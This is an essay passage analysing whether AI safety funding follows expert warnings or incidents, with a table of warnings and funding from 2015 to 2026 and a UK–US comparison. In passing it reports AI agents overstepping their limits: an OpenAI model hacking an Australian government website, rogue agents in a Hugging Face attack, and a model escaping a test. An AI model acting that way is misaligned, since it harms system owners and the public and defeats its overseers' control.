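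Some parts of AI safety resemble the better-funded cases. Finding and fixing software vulnerabilities is a clear task, and a company whose AI agents hack other people's systems may lose customers. If these comparisons are a good guide, cybersecurity will attract money more easily than research on whether models are hiding their intentions.

### The false alarms that people forget

Lists of ignored warnings are a biased sample. People search the record after a disaster and usually find someone who predicted it. Few people go back to warnings that came to nothing, and a warning that led to successful prevention can look like a false alarm.

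An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, of which 20 are correct, and governments fund a response to half of the correct warnings and half of the false ones. The funding prevents eight of the ten disasters it targets. The other twelve disasters occur, ten of them after governments ignored the warning. Someone who studied only those twelve would conclude that governments ignore 83% of warnings, when the true figure is 50%.

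In 1976 the US government responded generously to a swine flu warning that turned out to be a false alarm. After an outbreak at an army base, President Gerald Ford proposed vaccinating the whole country, and Congress supplied $135 million within weeks. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, but the pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme after some recipients developed a rare nerve disorder. A history of ignored pandemic warnings would omit the episode, although it may have made later officials more reluctant to act on such warnings.

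The research on attention has the same weakness to differing degrees. Birkland's cases are all events that happened, so they can't show how governments treat warnings in general. Peters and Hogwood covered every policy area, but their count omits problems that never led to a new agency. *Strategic prioritisation* (Chawla, Schmunis and Zindel, 2023) describes Covid-19 as a pandemic that came "despite decades of warnings", but that description doesn't show how many other dangers experts warned about over the same decades.

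A fair test of whether resources follow warnings would start with a list of warnings from experts of similar standing, compiled as they were made, and track what happened after each. Without such a list, we can say that societies sometimes fail to fund a response to good warnings, but not that they usually fail. We also don't know yet whether the warnings about AI are good ones.

### What followed the AI warnings

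| Period | Warning or incident | Money that followed | Lag | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | FLI's letter on research priorities | $10 million from Musk, and a doubling of the field's spending in 2016 | Gift in the same year, most work from 2016 onwards | Yes, though some grants were due to end in 2018 |
| 2023 | Pause letter in March, extinction statement in May | £100 million for a British taskforce, $10 million a year for CAISI, OpenAI's computing pledge | About a month in Britain, a year in the United States | AISI survived, CAISI's money stayed flat, OpenAI's team closed in 2024 |
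| 2024–2025 | Resignations at OpenAI, FLI's call for a ban on superintelligence | Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled to $351 million, but Britain planned a cut for AISI | No clear link | Private giving grew again, and Britain reversed the cut |
| 2026 | Hugging Face attack, employees' letter, Amodei's essays | £120 million planned for AISI, and $1.85 billion expected from private funders | Three months to Britain's announcement, while some private plans came first | Too early to tell |

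The first two rows fit the panic-and-neglect pattern badly, because money arrived in 2015 and 2023 without a serious AI accident. Other events may have prompted the funding. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* dates the early growth from the publication of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. By 2023, ChatGPT had shown millions of people what AI could do.

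Part of the early increase in the field's spending also came from higher pay and added little work. Several key researchers had moved from non-profits to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which paid them much more.

The short lag between the pause letter and British funding in 2023 is misleading. The government announced the £100 million in April, a month after the letter, but it had announced the taskforce before the letter appeared. The letter may have increased the sum or changed the taskforce's priorities, but it can't have prompted the idea.

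After 2023, public and private money went in different directions. CAISI's flat funding and Britain's planned cut look like the later stages of Downs's cycle. Britain published its planned cut in October 2025, the same month as the call for a ban on superintelligence. But Coefficient Giving was then doubling its commitments, which Downs's theory would not predict. Its money came mainly from one family, whose interest doesn't depend on the public's.

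### Did the 2026 money follow the warnings or the incidents?

Company pauses have the clearest link to incidents. OpenAI's two training pauses each came within weeks of an incident involving its own agents. Public warnings in earlier years had not led to a comparable pause.

Britain's decision is harder to explain. The Straits Times reported the plan amid growing concern about cyber risks. News had emerged in September that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website that held health statistics. On 22 October, two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world took websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The Treasury had almost certainly settled the figures before then, so the PHP scare could explain the timing of the announcement but probably not the funding.

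The purposes of the spending are better evidence of what prompted it than its date is. The £40 million unit for investigating rogue AI agents closely matches what happened at Hugging Face. The £165 million biosecurity programme fits years of warnings about AI-assisted biological weapons much better than it fits the year's best-known incidents, none of which involved a pathogen, though Covid-19 may also have contributed. The cyber-defence projects could be a response to either the warnings or the incidents. Britain therefore seems to have responded to both.

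In the United States, Representative Obernolte had already proposed more money for CAISI in June 2026, the month before OpenAI disclosed the attack. At a hearing in the week of the disclosure, he cited the attack as proof that the centre's work was urgent, according to FedScoop. The administration's request for an increase was part of the normal budget cycle.

Much of the private money was also on its way before July. The OpenAI Foundation was already finalising grants in June, and Coefficient had more money than its staff could give away. But Coefficient committed $352 million in August, soon after the attack. Most large grants take months to prepare, but Coefficient can approve one in under two weeks, so some of the August money could have been a reaction to the attack.

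Even a perfect record of dates would not prove what caused the funding, because more capable AI can lead to warnings, incidents and funding alike. Within a few months, a stronger model can alarm its developers and escape from a test, and a donor who sees its abilities can decide that time is short. Rising share prices make some donors richer over the same period. Warnings and incidents also affect each other. Amodei, for example, gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The three-month lag before Britain's Budget partly reflects the Budget's usual autumn date.

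Comparing countries removes some of these difficulties. The American and British governments faced the same warnings, incidents and models. Within about three months, Britain planned to increase AISI's budget, while the United States, where most of the companies are based, had enacted no increase for CAISI after more than four. The difference must come from something else, such as Trump's hostility to AI regulation, Congress's failure to pass its spending bills on time, or AISI's closer ties to the head of government.
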